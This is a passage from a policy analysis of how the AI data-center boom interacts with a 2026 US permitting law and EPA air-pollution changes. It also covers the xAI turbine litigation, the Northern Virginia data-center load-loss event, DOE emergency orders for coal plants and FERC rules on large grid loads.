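Critics think this makes the rest of NEPA almost pointless. Sankar (2026) argues in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that without meaningful remedies the law will be "virtually impossible to enforce," especially against officials acting in bad faith. Bookbinder calls the act an effective repeal, because an agency with little money and a strict deadline has no reason to do a careful study if a bad one can't endanger the project. But he concedes that the change is smaller than it looks. Judges had already become reluctant to cancel permits over weak studies, particularly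 since *Seven County*, because agencies usually reach the same decision again.

The best reply from supporters comes from lawyers at Arnold & Porter. C2ES Action (2026), a group that backs clean energy and supported the bill, hired them to examine the objections of 17 state attorneys general. The lawyers point out that NEPA is rarely the only law that applies. With some exceptions, courts keep their usual powers under the other statutes, and agencies will still need good environmental analysis to defend their permits in lawsuits under those statutes.

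This is reasonable for many projects but less reassuring for data centers, because their most common federal permit, for filling wetlands, seems to be one of the exceptions. Bookbinder (2026) writes in *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* that a court reviewing such a permit under the Clean Water Act may order the Corps to fix a defect only if it presents an "imminent and substantial danger" to health or the environment. The slow loss of a marsh might not meet that standard.

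#### Who can sue

Only people who commented during the public comment period can now sue, and only over an issue they raised themselves. They must also allege "direct harm," which Bookbinder says the bill doesn't define.

Some version of this rule is fair, because an agency should have a chance to correct a mistake before it has to defend itself in court. But the agency gets that chance no matter who points out the mistake. Under this rule, if a fishing club warns that warm discharges will kill trout and a neighbor comments only on noise, the neighbor can't later sue about the trout, even if the agency's answer to the club made no sense. Companies with permanent legal staff will also find it easier than residents to list every possible issue in advance.

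The act's NEPA reforms do require public comment, according to *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), an explainer from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports faster permitting. Several agencies had made comment optional after the White House withdrew its regulations. Agencies now have until June 1, 2027, to rewrite their procedures again. The requirement to have commented applies only to projects whose comment period comes after the act's signing.

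#### Nationwide permits

The Corps's nationwide permits, which set uniform conditions for a class of projects, now last ten years instead of five. The longer term spares companies from redesigning a project because a permit changed during construction. It also means the Corps has to reconsider the conditions, and hear from the public about them, half as often. According to Bookbinder, the act also narrows the effects the Corps must consider when it writes these permits.

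The four changes affect procedure, but the last also affects a substantive limit, the half-acre cap in a nationwide permit. If the Corps later raised the cap to three acres, a critic might have to wait ten years for the next scheduled review.

#### Permits that agencies can't reopen

The most disputed part of the act, headed "project certainty," bars agencies from revoking, suspending or materially altering a federal permit that was in effect on or after November 6, 2026, if doing so would interfere with building or running the project. Developers wanted this partly because the government had turned against wind farms that already had their permits.

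Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposed the bill, objects in its *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) that the bill's protection for permits covers far more than energy, including data centers on public land, and that a later administration could not withdraw a permit that an earlier one had issued illegally. Arnold & Porter's lawyers disagree, noting that the provision exempts court orders and actions "taken pursuant to any applicable law or regulation," which they think lets agencies keep enforcing general rules.

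A court will have to decide how broad that exemption is. If Arnold & Porter's reading is right, the provision mostly prevents political retaliation, but if the critics are right, it would be the largest loss of protection in the act, since a review completed in 2027 could govern a site for decades after scientists learned it was wrong. Reformers who argue that the new rules can be corrected if problems arise should worry about this provision, even if they like the rest of the act.

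### A data center outside Canton

Amazon is backing a data center where the suburbs of Canton, Ohio, give way to small farms. The project needed one federal permit, for work in streams or wetlands, and the Army Corps of Engineers issued a streamlined one in August 2025 without giving the public a chance to comment. Krista Meredith, a nurse practitioner who lives nearby, found out about the project the following winter, when construction equipment was already on the site. Hundreds of people signed a petition against it. An Amazon spokesperson said the company tries to choose sites where it can leave streams and wetlands undisturbed.

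The project got its permit only weeks after Order 14318, so the order's shortcuts can't have helped it much. Willson attributes the easy approval to *Sackett*, which has made projects like this one eligible for streamlined permits.

Before December 2026, a neighbor who thought the Corps had neglected its NEPA duties would have had until August 2031 to sue. The case would have been hard to win, because the Corps studies a streamlined permit's effects when it writes the general terms and usually does no new study for each site. But a neighbor who won could at least have asked the court to cancel the approval and stop work.

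The new law leaves very little of that. Joule Post reports that the 150-day limit applies to any suit filed since the signing. If the 150 days run from the permit, they ended in the last days of December 2025 or in January 2026, about when Meredith learned that the data center was coming. Even a neighbor who had sued in time could now get only a corrected study. And if the permit was still in effect on November 6, 2026, the Corps would have trouble reopening it.

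Neighbors of a similar project approved in 2028 could sue over NEPA only if they had commented, but a streamlined permit usually has no comment period for the individual site. The public can comment when the Corps writes the nationwide permit, which will now happen once a decade. Courts may decide that people keep the right to sue if they had no chance to comment on the site. If courts don't, residents would have to object to the nationwide permit years before anyone proposed a data center next door.

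However, most of what Meredith lost was gone before Congress acted. The streamlined permit had no comment period, and the new law mainly affects what she could do afterwards.

### Data centers' costs and the argument over who benefits

Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, reported that the act will require federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. States can use the money to lower other customers' rates, and utilities must report separately how much power they sell to data centers. The act also promises local governments technical help in assessing proposed projects, though Liu and colleagues found that the details remained unclear.

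Senator Martin Heinrich's office, citing the consultancy Grid Strategies, estimated that data centers could pay about $55 billion toward transmission over the next decade, roughly $35 billion more than under current policy. The extra $3.5 billion a year across the industry would matter to households that might otherwise pay it, but it probably won't discourage many data centers. These clauses protect people's electricity bills but do nothing about noise, water or exhaust.

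Both sides exaggerated how the act would affect data centers, and Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) concluded that neither was right. Earthjustice warned that the act would "fast-track the dirty data center buildout," and a senior House Democrat said the bill was really about data centers and their energy supply. Some supporters replied that it wouldn't help data centers at all.

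Data centers will benefit mostly through their power supply. Experts told Liu and colleagues that they expect the act to speed up the transmission lines that data centers need. Gas pipelines and power plants that need federal permits will also face less risk in court. In *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, Blum (2026) called the act a major boost for the AI boom. But the act doesn't give the imagined campus zoning approval, and if the campus needs no federal permit, the new limits on lawsuits don't affect it directly.

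Because wind and solar farms also gain from these changes, climate and environmental groups are divided, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). C2ES Action says modeling it helped commission shows that the bill would lower electricity prices and carbon emissions from power plants. Bookbinder doesn't dispute that the transmission reforms are good, but he thinks they are worth too little. He cites a middle estimate by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that the bill would cut the power sector's annual greenhouse gas emissions by 3% in 2040. More than 120 legal scholars urged the House to amend the bill significantly or reject it, according to Gumm's *From Data Centers to Silencing Community Voices* (2026).

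### Whether AI caused the new law

AI does not appear to be the original reason for the 150-day limit. Senators Joe Manchin and John Barrasso proposed the same limit for energy and mining projects in 2024, before either executive order on AI infrastructure. The SPEED Act also included it. The Institute for Progress describes the new law as the result of years of bipartisan effort, with energy infrastructure as its main focus.

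Congress also had a bill that was only about AI, the Protect American AI Act of 2026. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 8037 (119th) Bill Overview*, it would stop courts from canceling federal permits for data centers because of flawed environmental reviews. The reviews would go back to the agency, appeals courts would hear the cases, and opponents would have 90 days to sue. Apart from the shorter deadline, this is very close to the general law that Congress enacted. That law had the same remedies and was already moving through Congress, so the AI industry's allies didn't need a special one. People who think AI drove the reform can still cite the bill as evidence of what those allies wanted.

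In the final debate, AI may even have made the law harder to pass. Only hours after the text came out, opponents were already planning to campaign against the bill by tying it to data centers, according to a leaked transcript cited by Heatmap News. Supporters defended the bill by emphasizing how much data centers would have to pay. If the race for AI won over legislators, supporters would be expected to promote the bill's benefits for AI and opponents to avoid the subject.

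AI still influenced the law's timing. Data centers' demand for power, and voters' anger about their electricity bills, gave Congress a reason to act in 2026 on ideas that had failed in 2024, which is why the law has "affordability" in its title. The public's worry about what data centers were doing to electricity prices explains the law better than the companies' hurry does.

The act tightens some rules as well as loosening others. The November text includes a Department of Energy Nuclear Transparency Act, which requires the department to announce certain actions on nuclear facilities publicly. After the department's reactor orders were rewritten in secret, this is a small sign that Congress can restore some openness while it speeds up permits.

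AI clearly prompted the two executive orders, but a statute and two Supreme Court rulings have the greatest effect on environmental review, and none of the three depends on the race for AI. If demand for data centers collapsed next year, Order 14318 would lose most of its purpose, but a town would still have only 150 days to sue over a new highway upstream.

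## Air pollution rules for power plants at data centers

If the imagined campus avoids wetlands, the air permit review for its gas plant may be the only official study of how the plant affects its neighbors. Unlike NEPA, air rules also cap pollution directly. If the rush to build data centers is exposing people to more harm, and not only speeding up decisions, the effect should be easier to find under air rules than under most other rules.

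The EPA has so far loosened fewer air pollution limits than headlines such as Insurance Journal's *EPA Says Power for Data Centers Can Sidestep Pollution Laws* (2026) suggest. The bigger risks come from proposals the agency hasn't finished and from turbines that one AI company has run without an air permit.

### How a gas plant gets an air permit

New Source Review, the Clean Air Act's permit program for new plants, classifies them by how much they could emit in a year. A plant above the threshold is a major source and must meet requirements for pollution controls and computer modeling before construction starts. For gas turbines, the threshold is usually 250 tons of a pollutant where the air is clean, and much lower where it isn't. Smaller plants need only a simpler minor-source permit.

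If the campus runs 500 megawatts of simple-cycle turbines, which don't reuse their waste heat, all year with burners that hold nitrogen oxides to 25 parts per million of exhaust, a common level, the plant will emit about 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides. Emissions will fall to about 200 tons if the state requires catalysts that cut the concentration to 2.5 parts per million. The official who decides what counts as the best available control can therefore change the plant's nitrogen oxide emissions tenfold.

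Federal performance standards also set maximum emission rates for new turbines, and other rules cover toxic pollutants such as formaldehyde.

The Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, caps the power industry's total sulfur dioxide emissions and requires each plant to have an allowance for every ton it emits. The program also limits nitrogen oxides from coal plants. Plants have to monitor their emissions and report them to the EPA, which publishes the figures. Power plants now emit about 95% less sulfur dioxide than in 1990. In *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale gives the program much of the credit.

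### The exemption for islanded plants

On July 16, 2026, Aaron Szabo, head of the EPA's air office, wrote in a memo that the Acid Rain Program doesn't apply to power plants with no connection to the larger grid. The EPA (2026) explained that the program covers facilities that sell electricity or have to report to the Energy Department as generating units, and that these plants do neither. Several companies and states had asked for clarity, but the agency didn't name them.

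Szabo's only example closely resembles the imagined campus. It is a plant with about 500 megawatts of gas turbines and engines that would power only the data center next door. Another company owns the data center, so the plant's owner would presumably sell it the electricity. That seems to conflict with the claim that islanded plants don't sell electricity.

In Earthjustice's *Acid Rain Program and “Islanded” Power Generation Facilities* (2026), lawyers from two environmental groups asked the EPA to withdraw the memo. They point out that the program's regulations define a utility as anyone who sells electricity. They argue that the EPA wrongly borrowed a narrower definition, covering companies that produce power "primarily for use by the public," from a 1990 Energy Department form. They seem to have the better argument about plants that sell to a separate company, but a weaker one about a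 data center that generates its own power. The law firm WilmerHale thinks the exemption is more open to legal challenge and reversal because the EPA used guidance instead of a regulation.

Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA excuses data centers from acid rain regs* that the exemption frees islanded plants from the sulfur dioxide trading program and from curbs on nitrogen oxides. Both changes make little difference for a gas plant. Pipeline gas contains so little sulfur that the 500-megawatt plant would emit only about 13 tons of sulfur dioxide a year, while a coal plant of that size without scrubbers could emit 20,000. The program's nitrogen oxide limits apply only to coal. New Source Review, the performance standards and the rules on toxic pollutants still apply to islanded plants, so the exemption alone would let the campus emit hardly any more than before. The exemption would matter far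 more for an islanded coal plant, which Szabo's reading would also cover.

The larger loss from exempting islanded power plants from the Acid Rain Program is public information about their emissions. Exempt plants may avoid the program's monitoring and reporting requirements, according to Parr Brown's *EPA Clarifies Acid Rain Program Applicability for Islanded Power Generation Facilities*. Other permits usually require some monitoring, but the Acid Rain Program publishes hourly data from plants across the country in one database. People near an islanded plant might have to ask the state for the plant's records instead.

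Many plants may not stay exempt for long. The EPA warns that a plant that connects to the grid later may come under the program. According to Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand*, the research firm BloombergNEF expects most data centers to have grid connections.

### Proposals the EPA has not finished

In September 2026, Harder (2026), in *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers*, reported that the EPA was considering a rule that could treat some temporary gas turbines as mobile equipment. That would add to three other changes, which are at different stages:

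| Change | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Islanded plants leave the Acid Rain Program | Guidance, July 16, 2026 |
| Some construction may start before a major-source permit | Proposed May 11, 2026 |
| States may drop public notice for minor-source permits | Proposed July 7, 2026; comments closed August 21 |
| Some portable turbines count as mobile equipment | Under consideration in September 2026 |

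Of the four, only the guidance appears to have been in effect in mid-October (Jones, 2026, *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift*).

The May proposal would let developers build the parts of a plant that don't emit anything, such as foundations, wiring, piping and concrete pads, before they have an air permit. The state could still refuse the permit, and the developer would then lose the money it had spent. But the NRDC Action Fund's *Help Stop Data Centers from Polluting Your Air* warns that once a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a site, regulators will feel great pressure to approve the permit.

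Early construction could also weaken the emission limit itself. Suppose the campus's developer lays foundations and pipes for turbines without catalysts, and the state then proposes to require catalysts. The developer can reply that rebuilding the site would cost too much, and regulators may consider cost when they choose the best available controls.

The July proposal concerns smaller sources. States now have to give the public notice and 30 days to comment before approving certain minor-source permits, and the EPA would let each state decide whether to keep doing so. The agency says this will empower states, while environmentalists say it will silence communities, according to *EPA proposal could sideline the public on data center permits* (Chemnick, 2026). *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback* (Jones, 2026) reported that the EPA received more than 4,200 comments.

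In July 2026 three environmental groups gave notice that they intended to sue over two data center campuses in San Antonio, alleging that the developers had split two gas plants and 151 diesel generators among several minor-source permits to avoid stricter review. One permit, for the power developer VoltaGrid, caps nitrogen oxides at 49.97 tons a year, and the local threshold for a major source is 50 tons. If regulators counted that plant together with equipment that emits another 60 pounds a year, the combined source would be major. A large diesel generator can emit that much in a few hours.

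The threshold is meant to give companies a reason to pollute less, so a cap just below it isn't proof of cheating. The dispute is about whether the developers drew each plant's boundaries honestly, which neighbors would find harder to check without public notice.

In May 2025 the EPA clarified that diesel generators may also run outside emergencies for up to 50 hours a year under certain conditions, for example to prevent a voltage collapse on the local grid, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Releases Guidance on Securing Grid Reliability With AI* (2025).

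### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Litigation is already under way over whether turbines can be treated as mobile equipment. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now owned by SpaceX, powered its Colossus data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines on trucks and trailers. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the civil rights group NAACP, counted at least 35 at the Colossus site and says xAI installed them without the required permits. The county health department approved 15 permanent turbines in Memphis in July 2025.

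Across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, xAI started running 18 turbines in the summer of 2025 and had 57 by June 2026, according to court filings described by Mississippi Today and cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The NAACP sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI and a subsidiary had installed and operated 27 of the turbines without an air permit in the last five months of 2025.

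xAI argues that the turbines are mobile and therefore exempt. Tractors and portable generators don't need air permits, but their manufacturers have to meet federal engine standards instead. The EPA has no such standards for portable turbines yet. In January 2026 it only promised to exclude them from its rules for stationary turbines if it adopts some, and it acknowledged concerns about running many temporary turbines in one place. Under xAI's reading, then, a company could park dozens of turbines beside a town and face neither a permit nor an engine standard.

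In June the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side, and the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security and disclosed that the military had used xAI's Grok model to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war, according to *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026). The Justice Department also claimed the power to end the suit.

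Judge Debra Brown rejected that claim in October but let the government take part in the case (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). On October 30 she refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air plan (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026) and that the NAACP has the right to sue (Ireland, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, 2026). She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. Because her ruling rests on the state's plan, a new EPA rule on portable turbines might not help xAI unless Mississippi changed its plan too.

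This case supports the critics more directly than the nuclear or NEPA reforms do. The government invoked AI's military importance to stop a court from enforcing an existing pollution law, which goes well beyond asking for a faster permit. Grok's usefulness to the military doesn't change how the turbines affect the air. A judge who found a violation could give xAI time to install better controls instead of shutting down the data center.

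It's harder to tell how much pollution people have breathed. The Southaven plant can emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, 400 tons of fine particles and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Earthjustice represents the NAACP, and these figures are potential emissions, not measurements. Actual emissions will be lower if many of the turbines are spares or run only part of the time.

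Tests by the city of Memphis in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they were brief and left out ozone. University of Tennessee researchers used satellite data and found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels right around xAI's site had risen 79% since the company arrived. Satellites measure the gas in the whole column of air above a place, so the increase suggests higher emissions but doesn't show how much people breathed in.

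### The 10% estimate

Carbon dioxide is easier to estimate because it matters little where a plant emits it. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), published on November 11, calculated that the gas plants announced for US data center sites would raise emissions by 10% of the power sector's 2025 total if companies built and ran every one.

The same report puts the plants' emissions at 345 million tons a year, about 23% of the 2025 total, not 10%. The lower figure probably subtracts the emissions from the grid power that the data centers would otherwise use. In August, *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) reported 318 million tons from 99 proposed plants, and an increase of up to a third if the plants ran at full output. These percentages are hard to compare without knowing whether each counts all of the plants' emissions or only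 the increase over grid power.

All of them assume that the announced plants will be built, which is unlikely. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF counted 165 gigawatts of US proposals at every stage of planning and did not present the total as a forecast. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that data centers worldwide had only 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power in operation in March 2026. BloombergNEF's *Six things to know about BNEF’s new US data center capacity outlook* reports that the firm could match only 56% of an earlier total of 124 gigawatts to a target start date. Turbine makers couldn't supply the rest quickly even if it went ahead.

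Still, plants that get built may run longer than planned. BloombergNEF warns that owners who meant to use gas only until they were connected to the grid may find it cheaper to keep using it. According to its page on data centers, the EPA has repealed its 2024 rules for power plants and proposed to repeal the remaining greenhouse gas standards, so federal carbon limits are unlikely to stop them. The estimate also leaves out coal plants that the Energy Department has kept open by emergency order.

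None of this measures the air pollution that people nearby breathe. A plant without catalysts emits about as much carbon dioxide as a plant with them, but it may emit ten times the nitrogen oxides.

### The EPA's defense and the missing data

The EPA says its changes would speed up development without weakening environmental protection. This is mostly right about the limits on gas plants leaving the Acid Rain Program. It is less convincing for the construction proposal, because money already spent can influence which controls an official requires. A rule on portable turbines would replace one set of limits with another, so its effect would depend on how strict the new engine standards were.

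Szabo also argues that on-site power protects households from higher electricity bills and keeps the United States ahead in AI. The point about bills has support outside the industry. Grist's *The rush to power data centers is weakening the Clean Air Act* reports that regulators and consumer advocates had spent months urging data centers to make their own power. But the exhaust would fall mostly on the people who live downwind, even though the savings would be spread across a utility's customers.

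To find out whether those people are worse off, researchers would need:

- hourly emissions from each turbine, with a record of when its pollution controls were working;
- readings of nitrogen dioxide, fine particles and formaldehyde at ground level, upwind and downwind, beginning before the first turbine starts;
- ozone readings farther away, because nitrogen oxides take time to form ozone;
- an estimate of what the same plant would have emitted under an ordinary permit, and what the grid would have emitted in its place.

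If pollution in Southaven rises when the turbines run hard and the wind blows toward the monitors, the critics are right that people are breathing more of it. If it barely changes, the EPA and xAI have a much better case, at least for local exposure. Hourly emissions would be the easiest of these data to get, but islanded plants no longer have to report them under the Acid Rain Program. The EPA could still collect them, because the Clean Air Act lets it demand emissions records from plants outside that program.

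## Grid reliability and emergency orders

Urgency about AI has mostly loosened environmental and nuclear rules, but it has also led to stricter grid rules. One reason may be that blackouts also shut down data centers, while the exhaust from the centers' turbines mostly harms other people. The Energy Department has used emergency powers to keep old coal plants open, which may help reliability but costs money and adds pollution.

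### How much spare power a grid needs

A grid needs more generating capacity than its customers ever use at once, because power plants break down and heat waves are sometimes worse than forecast. The extra capacity, as a percentage of peak demand, is called the reserve margin. A region with 115 gigawatts of capacity and a peak of 100 gigawatts has a margin of 15%.

If data centers add 8 gigawatts of demand and nobody builds new supply, the peak rises to 108 gigawatts and the margin falls to about 6.5%. If plants totaling 8 gigawatts then fail on the hottest day, the region has 107 gigawatts left and is 1 gigawatt short. Without the added demand, the same failures would have left 7 gigawatts to spare. Restoring the 15% margin would take about 9.2 gigawatts of new capacity.

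PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. It holds auctions that pay power plants in advance to be available. The auction for the year starting in June 2027 fell 6.6 gigawatts short of PJM's reliability requirement, as FERC (2026) noted in an order on PJM's plan to connect new power plants faster. The shortfall leaves PJM's customers with less protection from outages, even though nobody loosened the requirement.

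PJM expected its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centers, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). One utility, AES Ohio, forecast enough new demand by 2032 to nearly triple its current peak.

### The Virginia event of July 2024

Data centers can also endanger a grid that has plenty of power. On July 10, 2024, a piece of lightning protection failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. Automatic equipment switched the line back on several times to check whether the fault had cleared. The line faulted six times in 82 seconds, and each fault made the voltage nearby dip for a fraction of a second.

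Data centers have batteries and diesel generators to protect their servers from such dips. In one common design, equipment that detects three dips within a minute moves the servers to backup power, where they stay until someone reconnects them by hand. About 60 data centers left the grid almost simultaneously without the utility disconnecting them, which removed roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand, more than a large reactor produces.

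The region suddenly had far more generation than it needed, so voltage and frequency rose. Operators brought the voltage down, and there was no blackout. But if a much larger group of data centers disconnected at once, the rise could make power plants shut off to protect themselves, which could leave the grid short of power within seconds.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes mandatory reliability standards under FERC's supervision, reviewed the event in January 2025. It warned that operators plan for the sudden loss of a big power plant but not for the loss of so much demand. In September 2025 it sent grid companies an alert recommending that they study how large loads behave during faults and set requirements for those loads before connecting them. Companies must report how they respond to the alert but don't have to follow its recommendations.

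A bigger gap is that NERC's mandatory standards apply only to companies that register as owners, operators or users of the high-voltage grid, and data centers generally haven't had to register. NERC has since begun work on binding standards and on ways to apply them to the largest computing loads.

The obvious fix is a "ride-through" requirement, under which a data center must stay connected through brief dips in voltage, as many power plants already must. The owner of the imagined 500-megawatt campus might object, because it bought the backup equipment to protect expensive servers. Disconnecting made sense for each of the 60 data centers in Virginia, but it was dangerous because they all did it at once. The reformers' complaint about outdated rules applies here too, but updating these rules means adding new ones.

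### Emergency orders for retiring plants

When a region is short of capacity, the quickest remedy may be to keep running an old plant that was about to close. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order a plant to run during a war or an emergency. The emergency can come from a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity or power plants, or "other causes." The order must best meet the emergency and serve the public interest.

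These orders can override pollution limits. If a coal plant's permit lets it run for only 500 more hours this year and the secretary orders it to run for 600, the owner doesn't break the law in the last 100 hours. Congress attached conditions to this power in 2015:

- The plant may exceed its limits only during the hours needed to meet the emergency.
- The order has to minimize environmental harm as far as practicable.
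- It expires after 90 days at most, though the secretary can renew it if the emergency continues.

The law doesn't limit the number of renewals, so the main restraint on a long series of orders is the meaning of "emergency."

Earlier administrations used the emergency power for a few days at a time during extreme weather, according to *Court Strikes Down Trump Order to Keep an Aging Coal-Burning Plant Running* (Plumer, 2026). The current department also used it this way during a winter storm in January 2026, when it let grid operators call on backup generators at data centers. But since May 2025 it has also ordered several coal plants to stay available after their planned retirement dates. The law firm Jones Day (2026) lists J.H. Campbell in Michigan, Centralia in Washington, F.B. Culley and R.M. Schahfer in Indiana, and Craig in Colorado.

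The first plant, Campbell, was due to close in May 2025, and the department has renewed its order every 90 days. The Michigan Attorney General challenged the order of May 19, 2026, which she described as the fifth. Her office also said that the department had never before delayed a plant's retirement without a request from the utility or a local government body, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration leans on coal power plants to address rising energy demand*.

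#### How much the orders have to do with AI

AI is part of the background to these orders but not their formal basis. Trump's April 2025 executive order on grid reliability attributed a surge in electricity demand partly to AI data centers. A Department of Energy (DOE) study that July assumed 50 gigawatts of new data center demand by 2030 and warned that outages could become a hundred times more common. In the August 2025 order for Campbell, the secretary based the emergency on shortages of electricity and power plants "and other causes," according to DOE's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026). That finding did not include a sudden increase in demand, which the statute lists as a separate ground.

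The administration also wants to support the coal industry for its own sake, and it might have issued many of these orders without AI. Data centers make the orders easier to defend, because a region that expects electricity demand to grow rapidly has a better reason to keep an old plant running than one where demand is flat.

#### What Campbell costs

A lawyer for Consumers Energy, which owns the plant, told a court in May 2026 that the orders had cost a net $43 million so far, according to Inside Climate News. Michigan and the other challengers gave much higher estimates. Earthjustice, which represents some of them, cited a company figure of more than $600,000 a day, or about $220 million a year, which is five times the lawyer's figure. The daily figure isn't a reliable guide to the total because the two numbers may differ in the period they cover or in how income from the plant's electricity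 sales is counted.

Consumers Energy wants to recover the cost from customers across the Midwest. Closing Campbell had been part of a plan that the company expected would save its own customers $600 million by 2040.

In return, those customers get some extra reliability. Campbell can produce about 1.4 gigawatts. In the earlier example, keeping a plant of that size open would raise the reserve margin from 6.5% to 7.8%, which could prevent a blackout on a very bad day. The benefit is smaller if the utility has already arranged replacement supply. According to the environmental group EDF, the challengers say that the state, the grid operator and the utility had all planned for Campbell to close.

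#### The September 2026 ruling

On September 11, 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 3–0 that the Department of Energy had exceeded its authority (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). Judge Cornelia Pillard emphasized that states decide how to manage power generation, and that the federal government should step in only when states and grid operators can't or won't respond (Plumer). The court found no evidence of a genuine, imminent emergency (Jones, 2026, *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits DOE Emergency Power*).

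The department has a reasonable practical argument against waiting for an imminent emergency. Once a plant's owner lays off the staff and lets the coal contracts lapse, nobody can restart it during a heat wave. But this argument would apply to almost any retiring plant in a region with growing demand. If it were enough to justify an order, the secretary could take over a state's decisions about its power plants 90 days at a time, with no obvious end.

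The ruling canceled only the first Campbell order, which had expired in August 2025, and other challenges were still open. The same reasoning could invalidate the later orders unless the department can point to a more specific shortage. An Energy Department spokesman told Plumer that emergency orders had helped prevent blackouts during a winter storm, but didn't say whether the department would appeal. The department has a much stronger case for the storm orders, since a storm is clearly an emergency.

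### Faster connections and the cost of upgrades

The department has also tried to get data centers connected sooner. In its October 2025 request to FERC, it suggested that data centers that agree to use less power when the grid is strained could get faster connection studies, possibly within 60 days. If the imagined campus agreed to switch to its own turbines on the few days a year when the grid is most strained, the utility might not need to build as much before connecting it.

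Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that FERC's June 18, 2026, orders to the regional grid operators stopped short of what the administration wanted but kept the operators on a "short leash." White & Case noted that FERC could still write a rule for regions without a regional operator. The table compares the department's ideas, as FERC summarized them, with FERC's order to PJM.

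| Subject | Energy Department's request | FERC's order to PJM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of customer | Above 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts or more, connected at high voltage |
| Studies | Possibly within 60 days for flexible customers | PJM must justify its lack of specific procedures or propose some |
| Flexible customers | Faster connection | New kinds of service for customers that limit their use |
| Grid upgrades | Large customers might pay the full cost, perhaps with later credits | Clearer costs and standard agreements to recover them |

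FERC sought both speed and reliability in this order. It found that PJM's existing rules appeared unjust or unreasonable partly because they lacked study procedures and operating requirements for large loads. It also demanded a report within 30 days on how PJM would find enough generation for these loads.

The protection for other customers' bills is weaker. If a utility spends $200 million on lines and substations for the campus and the developer leaves after two years, a cost recovery agreement could keep households elsewhere from having to pay the remaining debt. But the agreement would be between whoever buys transmission service for the campus (often the local utility), the owner of the lines and PJM. The state would still have to make sure the utility collected the money from the developer.

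*FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC had not addressed who pays for upgrades to the wider network. The department, though it was the agency pushing hardest for speed, had raised the idea of charging large customers the full cost. That would have protected households better, at least if developers didn't later get the money back as credits. Congress later wrote a version of the idea into the December 2026 permitting act.

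FERC was stricter about data centers that share a site with a power plant. If a 1,000-megawatt plant starts selling half its output to a data center next door, the grid loses 500 megawatts of supply. In December 2025 FERC told PJM that the owner of an existing plant can't withdraw that capacity until the grid upgrades needed for reliability are in service, and must pay for those upgrades, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. The rule does less to protect the reserve margin than the transmission network, because new lines don't replace the lost generation.

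FERC also limited how much of their own generation large customers can subtract when PJM calculates how much grid service they need. Without such a limit, a campus with its own 500-megawatt plant could appear to need almost nothing from the grid, then suddenly need 500 megawatts if the plant failed. According to the law firm Blank Rome (2026), FERC approved a 50-megawatt threshold for this restriction in June 2026. The firm reports that FERC acknowledged possible economic consequences but said it had to weigh them against reliability and the risk of shifting costs to others.

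### Who loses power first

When a region runs short of power, utilities usually rotate outages among neighborhoods while sparing hospitals and other critical customers. It might be fairer to disconnect new data centers first, since the region would have had enough power without them.

Texas has adopted a version of this. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, four years after a winter storm caused outages that left millions of people without heat and killed more than 200. The law mainly covers new customers of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off during an emergency. The state's grid operator can also tell large data centers to reduce their use or switch to backup generators before it cuts off other customers. Diesel exhaust from the generators may reach neighbors for a few hours, but a blackout in freezing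 weather is much more dangerous.

The same law makes developers pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose whether they are seeking power for a similar project elsewhere in the state. These rules should discourage developers from asking several utilities for power when they intend to build only one data center. Texas passed all this while competing hard for data centers, which suggests that a state can seek them and still impose safety rules on them.

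In 2025 PJM proposed making some large loads accept cuts during shortages, but withdrew the idea after strong opposition, according to the trade group Advanced Energy United. The independent monitor of PJM's markets wanted to go further and make large loads wait until the region had enough capacity and transmission for them, but FERC denied its complaint, RTO Insider reported.

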